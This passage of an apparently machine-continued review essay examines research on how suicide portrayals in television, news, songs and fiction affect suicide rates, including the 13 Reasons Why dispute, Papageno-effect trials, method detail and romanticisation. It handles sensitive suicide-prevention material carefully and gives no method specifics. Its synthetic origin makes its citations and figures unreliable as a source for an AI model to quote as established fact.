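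Romer later obtained weekly figures, which did show a seasonal pattern, with adolescent suicides rising from March to April and falling during the summer holidays. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Seasonal changes in adolescent suicide explain controversial 13 Reasons Why findings* (2022), an account from Romer's institute, reports that the apparent effect disappears after adjusting for the seasons and other factors, such as the long-term trend. *Trends and Seasonality of Emergency Department Visits and Hospitalizations for Suicidality*, a study of young Americans from 2016 to 2021, found a similar pattern in hospital records. Visits and admissions were 15% more common in April than in January and 37% less common in July. But the seasons can't be the whole explanation, because both 2019 teams had already adjusted for them, and the main dispute is still over the long-term trend.

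Evidence from other countries is also inconclusive. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality* (2023), a review of 27 articles about the series, reports that Sinyor and colleagues counted 40 more suicides than expected among young people in Ontario in the nine months after its release, an increase of 18%. *Demographic Risk Factors for Suicide among Youths in The Netherlands* found no increase among young people there in March and April 2017, but the Netherlands has far fewer young people than the United States, so an increase the size of the American one would be hard to detect.

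More young Americans died by suicide in the spring of 2017 than in earlier springs, and the series may have contributed to some of those deaths. The March rise is the strongest evidence against blaming the series for most of the increase. The figure of 195 is not a reliable count of the deaths the series caused, because it depends on a forecast that may already have been too low before the first episode appeared.

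### The pooled results

Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide*, searched for every study that compared suicides or attempts in a population before and after a fictional portrayal. Twelve studies qualified, six on suicides and six on attempts. The reviewers rated four at moderate risk of bias and eight at serious risk.

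| Outcome | Studies pooled | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Suicides | 2 at moderate risk of bias | 1.18 (1.09 to 1.27) |
| Suicides | All 6 | 1.18 (1.00 to 1.40) |
| Suicide attempts | 2 at moderate risk of bias | 1.33 (0.84 to 2.09) |
| Suicide attempts | All 6 | 1.25 (1.07 to 1.47) |

The figure of 1.18 in the first row isn't comparable with the 1.13 that researchers found after celebrities' suicides. It comes from two studies of *13 Reasons Why*, one in the United States and one in Canada, which counted only young people, the audience the series was made for. It is therefore an estimate for one series, and the dispute about the trend applies to it too. The figure for celebrities covers people of all ages and many different deaths.

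Two of the reviewers had led those two studies. Because they had the original data, they could repeat their own analyses with a separate adjustment for the month before the release, which they couldn't do for other people's studies. The adjustment was sensible, and it helped their studies get a better rating.

The ratings are debatable. The study of the German serial was rated "serious", like every other pre-2017 study of suicides, and the reviewers generally criticized these older studies for not adjusting for long-term trends or other possible causes. The *Casualty* study was rated "moderate", although it covered only six weeks. Because the rating tool scores each weakness separately, a second broadcast does little to improve a study's rating, and most readers would probably find the German study more convincing than its rating suggests.

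When the reviewers added the older studies, the average stayed at 1.18 but the results varied widely, and an estimated 92% of that variation came from real differences between studies. Only the German serial and the two studies of *13 Reasons Why* showed a clear increase in suicides. The results may have varied so much because the older programmes had little in common. One study covered 15 storylines in American soap operas, of which only two included a death by suicide. Another covered *The Befrienders*, a BBC series about the Samaritans, a British charity that supports people in distress, in which only one of the 11 episodes ended in a suicide. A programme like that might well help some viewers, and averaging its effect with that of a drama about a suicide makes both effects harder to see. The reviewers also found signs of publication bias.

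An earlier meta-analysis by Ferguson, published online in 2018, found no evidence that fiction leads to imitation. Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues object that Ferguson pooled laboratory experiments with population studies, mixed suicides with symptoms of depression, and left out several important studies. These criticisms are fair, so Ferguson's analysis isn't good evidence that fiction has no effect, but they don't show that fiction in general has one.

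The American sociologist Steven Stack examined which kinds of studies detect imitation. Domaradzki reports that the odds of showing imitation were 4.03 times as high for findings about real suicides as for findings about fictional ones. If 20% of the findings about fiction showed imitation, for example, about 50% of the findings about real suicides would, which is 2.5 times the share rather than four. The ratio doesn't measure how large the effects were, and real and fictional portrayals also differ in other ways. Many studies of news look at celebrities, whose deaths are covered for days, while an episode of a soap opera is over in an hour. Still, the result agrees with the other evidence that fiction sometimes has an effect, but less reliably than a celebrity's suicide.

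### Identification and transportation

Psychologists have two main explanations for how fictional characters could influence people, identification and narrative transportation. Identification means adopting a character's point of view and sharing the character's feelings and aims. Domaradzki distinguishes horizontal identification, with someone of a similar age, sex or situation, from vertical identification, with someone famous or admired. Fictional characters can't have a celebrity's standing, so fiction should depend more on horizontal identification. Narrative transportation means becoming so absorbed in a story, in attention, imagination and feeling, that one stops disputing what it implies. A person can be absorbed in a story without identifying with anyone in it. A serial gives viewers hours for both, far more time than a short news report does.

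Population studies can test identification only crudely, by checking whether the people affected resemble the character. In Germany, the resemblance was close. After *Casualty*, self-harm by the exact method shown rose most among people aged 25 to 34, the character's age group, but the overall increase was slightly larger among women than men, perhaps because more women watched. The two American teams that studied *13 Reasons Why* disagreed on whether girls were affected. Bridge and colleagues suggested that boys identified with the heroine or with a minor male character. They may be right, but they suggested this after seeing the results. If a series can affect viewers who resemble the main character, a minor character or neither, the theory predicts very little.

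Asking viewers directly is better. Niederkrotenthaler, Stack and colleagues describe a survey by Hong and colleagues of 87 young people who came to an American emergency department because of suicidal thoughts or behaviour. About half had seen *13 Reasons Why*, and 51% of those said it had increased their risk. The risk was even higher among those who identified with the heroine. But being in a crisis may lead people to identify with a suicidal character, so identification could be a result of their risk rather than a cause.

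In an experiment reported in *Determining the effects of films with suicidal content*, Till, Strauss and colleagues (2015) showed each of three groups of adults a different drama about someone in a suicidal crisis. The character dies by suicide in one, overcomes the crisis in another, and dies of natural causes in the third. The researchers measured how suicidal the viewers were beforehand because they suspected that the same film would affect different people differently.

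Viewers who were less suicidal at the start had the stronger emotional reaction to the film that ended in suicide, perhaps because a person who has never considered suicide may be shocked by it. People with more suicidal thoughts tend to look in such films for ways to deal with their own problems. Distress is therefore a poor measure of danger, because a story that upsets most of its audience may do them no lasting harm, and a viewer at high risk may watch it calmly. An average over all viewers would hide this difference between the two groups, as does a national suicide rate.

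The sample in Till and colleagues' experiment limits how far the results apply, because participants were 27 years old on average and young, educated women were over-represented. The three films also differed in more than their endings. A letter printed with the *Authors' reply* listed camera positions, sound and lighting as other possible influences on how viewers react. To isolate the effect of the ending, researchers would need to show people the same film with two different endings, but making such a film is expensive.

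### Prose, poetry and lyrics

Almost all of this evidence is about screen fiction. Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues included books, songs, plays and theatre in their search terms and screened 3,696 publications, but all 12 studies that qualified are about television or streaming. This is partly because they accepted only studies that counted suicides or attempts in a population, which would have excluded an experiment in which people read a story. Domaradzki searched for newspapers, television and films, so that review would have missed most work on literature. In *Copycat Effects of Fictional Suicide*, Stack did set out to review quantitative research on novels and plays as well as films.

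One reason for the shortage is that a novel's effect on suicide rates is hard to measure. Millions of people watch a broadcast on the same evening, so researchers can count deaths before and after it. People read a novel over many years, so any deaths it contributes to would be spread too thinly to appear in a national rate. *13 Reasons Why* was adapted from a best-selling novel, but researchers disputed the effect of the series, which was easier to study because they knew its exact release date. For novels, historians have had to search for individual cases instead, as Mestas did for *The Sorrows of Young Werther*.

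A song can have a release date and a large audience, so it is easier to study in this way. The rapper Logic's 2017 song about calling a crisis line preceded a large increase in calls. But the song tells a story of getting help, so the increase doesn't show what a song that presents death as a relief would do.

The most relevant evidence for stories written by a language model is missing. The television findings give some reason to expect that a written story could influence a vulnerable reader, particularly one who resembles its main character. But a page of prose has no actors or music and may take only a few minutes to read, so the percentages from television can't be applied to it. Poetry differs from television even more. Many poems have no plot to absorb the reader and no character except the speaker. A reader may adopt the speaker's voice more readily than a viewer adopts a character's,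 or may simply admire the language.

Researchers could test written fiction more cheaply than film. A writer can change the ending of a short story and leave every other sentence alone, which would solve the main problem with the three films. Researchers could then randomly assign readers to one version and measure their suicidal thoughts before and after reading, with support available for anyone the story upset.

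## Can a story lower the risk of suicide?

If stories can raise the risk of suicide, some might also lower it. Researchers had discussed this idea for years before it was tested in the 2010 Austrian study that named the Papageno effect. The study was also meant to help show whether following health agencies' detailed advice on how to report suicide made a difference, which hardly anyone had checked even though journalists were already being given that advice.

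### How the Austrian study sorted the news

*Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide* combined the recommendations from 15 sets of reporting guidelines from around the world into a checklist. It covered, for example, whether an article quoted an expert, referred to a suicide epidemic or printed contact details for a support service. The researchers checked each of their 497 newspaper articles against the list, then identified four classes of article using latent class analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of articles whose features tend to occur together.

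| Class | Typical article | Average change in weekly suicides per 100,000 people | Correlation with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide case | A report of one person's death | +0.03 | −0.084 |
| Mastery of crisis | Someone who had suicidal thoughts but did not act on them | −0.08 | −0.111 |
| Epidemiological facts | Research and statistics | +0.14 | +0.124 |
| Expert opinion | Experts and prevention programmes | +0.13 | +0.095 |

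Nearly three quarters of the articles were in the first class. Only a little over 40 were in the mastery of crisis class, the only class followed by an average fall in suicides. The fall was small, less than one death a week in a region of a million people. Whether an article was in this class explained about 1% of the variation in how suicides changed.

An association like this is weak evidence of cause. Suicides also rose after articles that printed a support service's contact details, but hardly anyone would conclude that the contact details caused deaths. The researchers point out that expert comments often appeared alongside sensational material. Newspapers may also call an expert when local suicides are already rising. The favorable association could have a similar explanation. For example, editors might prefer to run a hopeful interview in a week with few deaths to report.

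The name of the class is also more specific than the checklist, which had no item for whether the person had coped. Suicidal thoughts that didn't lead to an attempt set the class apart. One of the researchers' examples is an article in which a singer remembers considering suicide for a second, before having a first hit record.

### Trials of recovery stories

*Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues, 2022) lists four published studies that compared portrayals of suicidal thoughts with later suicides. Three suggested that fewer deaths followed, and one found no association. The paper's meta-analysis pooled randomised trials instead, so editors' choices about what to publish can't explain its results.

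The reviewers found eight trials with 2,350 participants, six from Austria and two from Australia. The material ranged from 30-second videos and newspaper articles of about 500 words to a three-hour television documentary. The comparison groups received similar material on an unrelated subject, such as vaccination or the Boy Scouts. Because the reviewers obtained the original data for every participant, they could analyse more vulnerable people separately.

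| Participants and material | Trials | People analysed | Difference in suicidal ideation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More vulnerable people, personal recovery stories | 6 | 569 | −0.22 (−0.39 to −0.04) |
| All participants, personal recovery stories | 6 | 1,138 | −0.06 (−0.24 to 0.11) |
| More vulnerable people, with messages from peers and professionals added | 8 | 876 | −0.13 (−0.28 to 0.01) |

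To standardise the differences, the reviewers divided the gap between the two groups' average scores by how much scores vary from person to person. A difference of −0.22 means that the average person who had seen a recovery story scored lower for suicidal ideation than about 59% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the story had no effect.

Only the more vulnerable half of the participants analysed showed this benefit. The average effect across both halves was close to zero, so the other half can't have benefited much, if at all.

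"Vulnerable" is a loose term here. In four of the six trials it meant scoring above the middle of the sample, and one of those four scored people on how much they identified with the person in the article, not on suicidal thoughts. The reviewers had registered a plan to report results for more and less vulnerable people side by side, but later made the vulnerable group their main analysis. That change is defensible because prevention is mainly for people at risk, but the analysis they chose was also the one that gave a clear result.

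The reviewers describe a protective effect lasting up to four weeks, but the evidence for that duration is poor. Only one of the six trials in the main analysis followed people for four weeks. It tested the documentary, which was about men who had come through a crisis, and the difference was practically zero (−0.02, −0.33 to 0.29). It was also the only trial to use a standard questionnaire about suicidal thoughts. Of the other five, one used a word-association test and four asked people how important various reasons for living were to them, counting weaker reasons as more suicidal thinking. So the pooled effect mostly reflects how firmly people held to their reasons for living, either just after seeing the story or a week later.

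The trials also showed no clear effect on willingness to seek help (0.14, interval −0.15 to 0.43). But in a trial outside the meta-analysis, *Effects of suicide prevention videos developed by and targeting adolescents*, young people watched a short film in which an adolescent describes getting help and recovering. They reported lower suicidal ideation afterwards, and four weeks later they were still more inclined to seek help. Researchers in Vienna have since found a Papageno effect for posts on Instagram and other platforms (Medical University of Vienna, *Social media posts can reduce suicidal thoughts*, 2025).

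### A trial among people at higher risk

Most of these trials recruited from the general public, but Niederkrotenthaler and Till (2019), in *Effects of suicide awareness materials on individuals with recent suicidal ideation*, recruited 266 adults who had thought about suicide or attempted it in the past year. They randomly assigned each person to read one of three short articles online. In one, a woman named Martina describes her own crisis, her decision to call a crisis line, and how she and the counsellor worked through it. In another, an expert gives advice and tells the same story about a patient. The third is about a local campaign unrelated to suicide. All three included a box advertising the crisis line.

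The researchers scored suicide risk from 1 to 6, again based on participants' reasons for living. One week later, people who had read Martina's own account scored 0.71 points lower than the comparison group (95% interval 0.14 to 1.27). The expert's version had no clear effect.

The figure of 0.71 depends on a small number of people. Among the 51 participants with a recent attempt, readers of Martina's account scored 1.55 points lower than the comparison group. Among the other 215, they scored 0.13 points higher, which is well within chance. The 0.71 is the midpoint of these two results, so both groups count equally even though the second is four times as large. Weighting the results by group size would reduce the difference to about 0.2 points.

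Even the result for people with a recent attempt is uncertain. Those given Martina's account had scored about 0.7 points lower than the comparison group before they read anything. Their scores then fell by 0.75 points within a week, so the story may well have helped them. But more than half of participants didn't return for the one-week questions. The 2022 meta-analysis, which reused the data, had answers from only six people with a recent attempt who had read Martina's account.

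The comparison group's scores rose slightly just after reading, then went back down. Niederkrotenthaler and Till suggest that people who had joined a study about suicide may have felt let down by an article about a local campaign. They also can't rule out that the crisis line box had an unintended effect when shown without a related story. If either explanation is right, an unrelated text isn't necessarily neutral for someone in distress.

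### A song about calling a crisis line

The best-known evidence on deaths comes from Logic's song, released in April 2017, in which a caller tells a crisis line counsellor that they no longer want to live. The title was the American Lifeline's telephone number at the time. (The number is now 988.)

In *Association of Logic's hip hop song*, Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues (2021) used Twitter posts to identify when the song got the most attention: the three days after its release, the 28 days after Logic performed it at the MTV Video Music Awards, and the three days after a performance at the Grammy Awards. Using daily figures since 2010, they estimated how many calls and suicides would have occurred in those 34 days without the song, adjusting for the release of *13 Reasons Why*, several celebrities' suicides and National Suicide Prevention Week.

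The Lifeline received 9,915 more calls than expected, an increase of 6.9% (interval 4.6% to 9.2%). There were 245 fewer suicides than expected (interval 36 to 453), a decrease of 5.5%.

The increase in calls is convincing because it was clear after each of the three events and largest after the MTV awards, which kept people talking about the song the longest. Calls to the Lifeline had jumped before, but almost always after harmful events such as a celebrity's suicide, when deaths often rise too. This time there was no sign of a rise in deaths.

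The fall in suicides is much less certain, because it was statistically significant only when the researchers combined the three periods. Two smaller bursts of attention, after the video's release and after news reports about the rise in calls, coincided with slightly more suicides than expected. With those included, the association was no longer significant. The separate estimates for all five periods add up to about 141 fewer deaths.

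The two results are also hard to reconcile. If the extra calls had prevented all 245 deaths, one in 40 of those callers would otherwise have died within about a month. That is implausibly high, given Litman's estimate that only three or four in a hundred people at high risk die by suicide over a couple of years. Either the song mostly helped people who never called, or the true number was well below 245. The first explanation is possible, since the young man in the video also finds love and begins to talk with his family, and some listeners may have turned to people they knew.

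Like the ecological studies of harm, this study can't show who heard the song. It also had no figures by age, which would have helped because the MTV audience is young. Three of the researchers worked for the organisation that runs the Lifeline. The Suicide Prevention Resource Center, an American organisation, says in *Association of the Song “1-800-273-8255” with Lifeline Calls and Suicides* that the study is well designed but doesn't establish cause. Alexandra Pitman of University College London wrote in an editorial, quoted by Medical Xpress (2021), that the findings support the Papageno effect but researchers still need to work out how the song might have helped.

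### What protective stories contain

Martina's account and Logic's video have much the same plot. Someone is in a crisis with causes the audience can understand and comes close to acting on suicidal thoughts. They then reach out to another person, and things slowly improve. Both stories show how bad the crisis was.

It seems a story can convey hope in a neutral tone. In *Detecting Potentially Harmful and Protective Suicide-Related Content on Twitter*, Metzler, Baginski and colleagues (2022) drew up rules for sorting posts about suicide. They counted a personal story as one of coping if it conveyed some hope or recovery, or mentioned an alternative to suicide, even when the tone was neutral. They put stories of suffering without any of these elements in a separate category. The rules reflect what earlier research suggested would help, but the researchers didn't test whether the posts affected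 anyone. They also mention preliminary evidence that posts about suicidal thoughts may be protective even with no hint of coping.

Researchers have tested the narrator more directly than any other part of the story. In one trial from the 2022 meta-analysis, a physician gives advice on coping with a crisis, and in one version the physician has also been suicidal. Among more vulnerable readers, the difference from the comparison group was −0.28 for that version alone. It shrank to −0.12 when the reviewers included readers of the other version, in which the physician had not been suicidal. Neither result is clearly different from zero, but the pattern is consistent with the trial of Martina's account, where the results also favoured people who speak from experience. A coping story that a language model writes on instruction lacks this experience, which is a drawback if experience is what matters.

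There is less evidence on whether adding a lecture weakens a story's effect. Two trials in the meta-analysis tested advice without a personal recovery story. Short videos in which young people urged others to get help gave a difference of −0.17 (−0.57 to 0.24), and articles by a physician who treats suicidal patients gave 0.08 (−0.34 to 0.51). Niederkrotenthaler and Till cite two studies suggesting that brief messages telling people to seek help can have unwanted effects on those at risk. So advice alone looks less promising than a story, but these trials didn't test a good story that ends with a lecture. To test that, researchers would have to compare the same story with and without the lecture.

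The same is true of false happy endings. In *Young adult perspectives on media content related to suicide in South India*, a participant praised an article in which a woman decides to live because of her sister and mother, then opens a beauty parlour, marries and lives happily. Another participant had never seen a newspaper article about someone overcoming suicidal thoughts. Readers may enjoy such an ending without becoming any less likely to attempt suicide. Someone whose debts or illness will not go away might find it unconvincing, or feel worse by comparison. The film experiment can't show how believable a recovery has to be, because its films differed in more than their endings.

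Researchers have started asking the intended audience about these stories. Harness, Gardner and colleagues filmed young adults talking about how they had overcome a crisis for *A “Papageno” Story Interview Suicide Prevention Intervention for Young Adults* (2025). They asked other young adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the past month whether the films were acceptable and appropriate. The pilot had no control group, so it can't show whether the films lowered anyone's risk.

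### Comparing benefit with harm

Researchers have measured the harm from stories mostly by counting deaths across whole populations, and the benefit mostly by what volunteers report soon afterwards. This is partly because of ethical limits on trials, and partly because recovery stories rarely reach enough people to affect national figures. Of the Austrian newspaper articles, 234 were mainly about a death by suicide and only 26 were mainly about suicidal thoughts that nobody acted on. Logic's song was exceptionally successful, but less than a fifteenth as many people posted about it on Twitter as about *13 Reasons Why*.

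Only four of the 108 papers in Domaradzki's review reported a protective effect. All four were about newspaper strikes or new guidelines for reporting suicide. They suggest that fewer or more careful reports of suicide can save lives, but they are not evidence that hopeful stories can.

A trial that counted deaths would be practically impossible. Suppose a story lowered suicides by 5.5%, as the song may have done. At the American rate of about 10.5 suicides per million people a month, researchers would need roughly 480 million people in each group for a good chance of detecting the effect within a month. Even if they recruited only from the 9.4 million adults who had seriously considered suicide in the past year, and every suicide occurred among those adults, each group would need about 14 million people.

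Nobody can compare the 13% rise in suicides after a celebrity's death with a difference of 0.22 on a scale of suicidal ideation, or work out how many recovery stories would make up for one harmful report. An editor can more easily decide whether to publish a recovery story, because the trials give little sign that such stories harm vulnerable readers. Even a modest chance of helping is therefore a good reason to publish one.

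## Do method detail and romanticisation add to the risk?

Guidelines for reporting suicide ask journalists to leave out how the person died and to avoid making the death look glamorous. Sorensen, Lien and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Tool for Evaluating Media Portrayals of Suicide (TEMPOS)* that this advice is much the same in every country that has published guidelines. But the two recommendations rest on different evidence. Method detail is information about how a suicide was carried out, which a researcher can find and count in a text. Romanticisation means presenting suicide as beautiful, noble, peaceful or a solution to suffering, and careful readers can disagree about whether a text does that.

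### Cognitive availability

The usual explanation for the effect of method detail is what Florentine and Crane call cognitive availability, meaning how easily a method comes to mind. *The leading methods of suicide in Taiwan, 2002-2008* contrasts it with physical availability, or whether a person can obtain the means. According to Florentine and Crane, the media raise cognitive availability by giving technical information, sensationalising a method, and portraying it inaccurately in ways that encourage its use. A method the reader had never considered then seems feasible. *A Longitudinal Dynamic Perspective on Quality in Journalism* calls such information a shortcut because it spares a person in a crisis some of the work of deciding.

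Florentine and Crane describe a method that was almost unknown in Hong Kong until the press covered one death there in 1998. It then spread through East Asia. Few people died this way in Western countries, where the means were also available, so access alone can't explain the difference. Pirkis and colleagues describe interviews in Taiwan with 37 people who had survived an attempt by the same method. About 32 named media reports as a key influence on their choice, compared with very few of the 28 interviewees who had used another method.

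*Patterns and motivations for method choices in suicidal thoughts and behaviour* analysed a large online survey and found that the methods people had thought about were often not the ones they used in an attempt. Cognitive availability (how easily a method comes to mind) seemed to matter most for thoughts, while access to the means mattered more for attempts, which were also more likely to be impulsive.

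People who look for method information may differ from those who come across it. Another Taiwanese study in the review by Pirkis and colleagues found that deaths by the new method rose in weeks with more newspaper articles about it and in weeks when more people searched for it online. When the researchers analysed both together, only the searches were still associated with deaths. People who search for a method may already intend to use it, so this doesn't prove that searching is more dangerous than reading a newspaper. But a person who asks a chatbot for the same information is more like the searchers than the newspaper readers.

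### A how-to book in New York

In 1991 a book that advised terminally ill people on how to end their lives became a best-seller in the United States. Marzuk, Tardiff and colleagues (1993) compared suicides in New York City in the year after publication with those in the year before. Deaths by one of the two methods the book recommended rose substantially, but deaths by other methods and the overall suicide rate didn't change significantly.

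The researchers also looked for evidence that the people who died had seen the book, which few ecological studies attempt. Pirkis and colleagues report that 144 people died by one of the recommended methods in the year after publication. Fifteen of them had been exposed to the book, as shown by a copy at the scene or a note modelled on an example in it. Six of the 15 showed no sign of serious physical illness, although the author had written for the terminally ill. Fifteen is probably an undercount, since people can borrow a book or hear about its contents.

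The author objected that such figures exaggerate the share of readers with mental illness. When a terminally ill person followed the advice with relatives present, the coroner would usually record the illness as the cause of death, so the count would exclude those readers.

Marzuk, Tardiff and Leon (1994) then compared national figures for 1990 and 1991. Deaths by one recommended method rose from 334 to 437, and deaths by the other from 3,143 to 3,314, while the total number of suicides did not change. The book could still have caused additional deaths, rather than only changing how people died. The two increases add up to 274 deaths. Even if all 274 people would otherwise have lived, the national total might not have shown it, because a total of about 31,000 suicides a year can easily differ by 250 from one year to the next by chance.

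Pirkis and colleagues think it reasonable to say that the book influenced some people's choice of method, but find it less clear whether it led anyone to attempt suicide who would not otherwise have done so. The meta-analysis of celebrity suicides leaves the same question open because its 30% figure covers only deaths by the reported method.

### When a change of method costs lives

A text that changes only the method people use can still increase deaths if the new method kills more often. Suppose 1,000 people in a city attempt suicide each year by a method that kills one in 20, so 50 of them die. A widely read article then leads 100 of them to switch to a method that kills one in two. Of the 900 who don't switch, 45 die, and of the 100 who do, 50 die. Deaths rise from 50 to 95, although the number of attempts stays the same.

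A systematic review of means restriction, the policy of making a method harder to use, explains that an obstacle may prevent an attempt, delay it, or lead the person to substitute a less lethal method. All three improve the chance of survival, because many attempts are impulsive and people are often discouraged when their intended method isn't available.

When one method becomes harder to use, people don't simply switch to another. In a community trial in Taiwan, shops made the means of one method slower to buy. Deaths by that method fell, and deaths by other methods did not rise, although the most common alternatives were more lethal. This result weakens a common argument for including method detail, that a determined person will find a way regardless, because many people at risk are not that determined, at least not for long. However, *Methods of Suicide Used by People With Cancer*, a review,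 suggests that people may switch more readily between similar methods.

A new method can also attract new people. According to *Suicide Methods in Asia*, those who died by the method that spread from Hong Kong differed from those who used older ones, and some of them might not otherwise have died by suicide. A study of Taiwanese newspapers supports this. Deaths by the new method rose rapidly from 2001, while deaths by all other methods were fairly stable and fell only slightly towards the end of 2002. If people had only switched methods, deaths by other methods should have fallen about as much as deaths by the new one rose. Reporting, measured as reports per death, peaked before deaths did, so newspapers were not simply covering a growing number of deaths. But deaths stayed high after reporting declined, perhaps because people already knew about the method by then.

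### Newspapers in Toronto

Most journalists don't give instructions when they report on suicide. Sinyor and colleagues tested the separate elements of ordinary reporting in Toronto. They collected 6,367 articles about suicide that 13 publications ran between 2011 and 2014, and checked each one for elements that guidelines discourage or recommend. They then compared suicides before and after publication, as the Austrian researchers who named the Papageno effect had done. Hawley, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues later re-analysed the data in *Is the narrative the message?* (2022).

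| Element of the article | Articles | Suicides rose afterwards | Suicides fell afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement that suicide is inevitable | 44 | 59% | 32% |
| Method in the headline | 225 | 51% | 36% |
| Method described in detail | 812 | 46% | 41% |
| Method anywhere in the text | 3,153 | 45% | 41% |
| Message of hope | 282 | 42% | 41% |
| Unfavourable description of the person who died | 91 | 35% | 57% |
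| Suicide glorified or romanticised | 47 | 34% | 53% |
| All articles (approximate) | 6,367 | 44% | 42% |

The odds that suicides would rise were 1.97 times as high for articles that described suicide as inevitable (95% interval 1.07 to 3.62), after adjustment for other elements. They were 1.41 times as high for articles with the method in the headline (1.07 to 1.86). Including the method in the text made little difference, and detailed descriptions were hardly worse than brief mentions. The study therefore supports keeping the method out of headlines, but it is weak evidence that more detail leads to more deaths. It counted suicides by any method, so it would have missed a change that affected only how people died.

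Several results were unexpected. Messages of hope had no visible benefit. Suicides fell more often than they rose after articles that glorified or romanticised suicide. They also tended to fall after articles about certain methods, perhaps because readers found those methods repellent or because they are less often fatal. Suicides were slightly less likely to rise when more articles about suicide had appeared in the previous two weeks.

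Neither the expected results nor the surprising ones are very secure. Toronto had about four or five suicides a week, so a single death could decide whether an article counted as harmful. The publications ran about thirty articles a week. Those from the same day shared the same outcome, but the researchers treated them as independent, which makes the confidence intervals too narrow. They also tested at least 35 elements, of which one or two would look significant by chance. For one method, the association with more suicides was strong in 2011 and 2012 but absent in 2013 and 2014.

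Hawley and colleagues tried to look at whole stories instead of separate elements. They classed 2,882 articles as harmful because they reported either a celebrity's suicide or another person's suicide and its method. Another 355 articles had a protective element, such as an alternative to suicide, and didn't mention any attempt or death. Over the following four weeks, suicides rose or levelled off after the harmful articles, declined after the protective ones, and changed little after the rest.

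This looks more like what the guidelines predict, but the harmful group mixes fame with method detail. The researchers could have isolated the effect of the method by comparing reports of ordinary people's deaths that included it with reports that didn't. They had articles of both kinds, but put those without the method in the "rest" with everything else that fitted neither group. They also acknowledge that their groups only approximate the stories, because the original coders had recorded separate elements.

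Studies of changes in reporting practice also give mixed results. *Changes in suicide reporting quality and deaths in Ontario* found that newspapers described methods less often after national guidelines came out, but the number of suicides did not change. *Suicide epidemics* reports that after newspapers in Vienna changed their reporting of one method in 1987, deaths by that method fell by about 80% in the following six months. The Vienna newspapers also published fewer reports, so leaving out detail may not have been the main cause. The results may differ partly because the Vienna figure covers deaths by one method and the Ontario figure covers all suicides.

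### The evidence on romanticisation

Of the Toronto articles, 47 (less than 1%) glorified or romanticised suicide. Suicides rose after 16 of them and fell after 25. With so few articles, this result is compatible with either moderate harm or moderate benefit, and it does not show that romanticised reporting is safe.

Sorensen and colleagues rated 220 American articles from June 2018, after two celebrities had died by suicide within days of each other. Hardly any glamorised suicide, and the raters agreed less about glamorisation than about method detail, because it takes more judgement to recognise. A researcher who can't measure something reliably is less likely to find its effect, so romanticisation could matter a good deal even if studies like this one find little effect.

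Comparisons between countries are suggestive at best. Domaradzki reports that Hungarian and Japanese newspapers portrayed suicide more romantically than American, Finnish and German ones, which more often treated it as a matter of crime or mental illness. Domaradzki also repeats a claim that romantic reporting led to more suicidal acts in Hungary. But newspapers may well romanticise suicide because it is already common in their country or seen there as honourable, and comparing countries can't show which came first.

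There is somewhat more evidence that unattractive portrayals reduce imitation. In Toronto, suicides fell after 57% of the articles that described the person unfavourably, compared with about 42% of all articles. The pattern was similar for articles about people who had killed someone else before dying by suicide. Stack found no effect of the 1978 mass suicide in the religious community of Jonestown on the American suicide rate, and suggested that this was because the press had portrayed the deaths as the involuntary acts of cult members. But readers would have found it hard to identify with any of these people, however journalists wrote about them. These results do not justify insulting the dead, which would hurt their families and might discourage people in a crisis from telling anyone.

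### Seattle after Kurt Cobain's death

Kurt Cobain, the singer of the rock band Nirvana, died by suicide in Seattle in April 1994. Many of his fans were young, and several felt he had put their own unhappiness into words. David Jobes, a psychologist who studied the aftermath, told The Spokesman-Review that he and a colleague had been convinced it would be a disaster.

Seattle's response to Cobain's suicide was unusual. Press Gazette's *Cobain:death ‘deglorified’ in Seattle* reports that the British suicide researcher Keith Hawton said the city's press had heavily "deglorified" the death. Much of the coverage separated Cobain's music from the way he died. At a public vigil, speakers condemned the suicide and urged fans to get help.

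No clear rise in suicides followed Cobain's death. The Spokesman-Review reported 18 suicides in Seattle and the rest of King County over the next four weeks, including Cobain's own. In *The Kurt Cobain Suicide Crisis*, Jobes and Berman concluded that the expected Werther effect had not occurred, but that crisis calls had risen significantly. The local crisis clinic was receiving about 300 calls a day instead of the usual 200, according to The Seattle Times' *Man's Apparent Suicide Is Linked To Vigil For Cobain* (1994). At least one death was probably connected to Cobain's, as that headline indicates. Seattle Weekly mentions websites that list 19 or even 68 copycat suicides, but the King County statistics don't support such a wave.

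Eighteen deaths are too few to detect an ordinary Werther effect. If the county would normally have had about that many, a 13% rise would add two or three deaths, while chance alone often changes a count of 18 by about four in either direction. The Seattle figures make a large surge in suicides very unlikely, but they can't show that the coverage prevented the usual increase.

Even if there was no increase, tone is only one possible reason. Newsweek reports that Jobes also suggested outreach by crisis centres and the method Cobain had used, which may have put people off. Results from other countries don't fit the tone explanation very well either. In Australia, fewer people aged 15 to 24 died by suicide in the month after Cobain's death than in the same month of the previous five years. Domaradzki attributes this to cautious reporting, but the study itself, as cited by Pirkis and colleagues,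 reported that every television channel and newspaper covered the death in extensive detail. In France, suicides rose, although the press had covered his death less than that of a French politician in the same study.

### Why the two are hard to separate

Newspapers that romanticise suicide often describe methods too. *Investigating the impact of parallel media engagement initiatives on suicide reporting* compared 150 articles from Israeli tabloids with 150 from Canadian broadsheets. The tabloids mentioned a method in 65% of articles, compared with 25% in the broadsheets, and glorified suicide in 33%, compared with 0.7%. (The 33% should be about 42%, because only 120 of the Israeli articles were checked for glorification.) The tabloids also covered more celebrity deaths and printed more potentially harmful pictures. If suicides had risen more among tabloid readers, it would have been impossible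 to tell which of these differences was responsible. Sensational stories also tend to get more space and more prominent positions, so readers see more of everything in them.

Method detail and romanticisation can appear in the same sentence. Calling a method painless, for example, gives information about it and makes the death sound peaceful. Newspapers in East Asia reported how the new method worked and conveyed images of a calm death and an intact body, and *Suicide Methods in Asia* treats those images as part of the method's appeal. Florentine and Crane's account of cognitive availability also includes sensational and inaccurate portrayals, so it doesn't fully separate information from tone.

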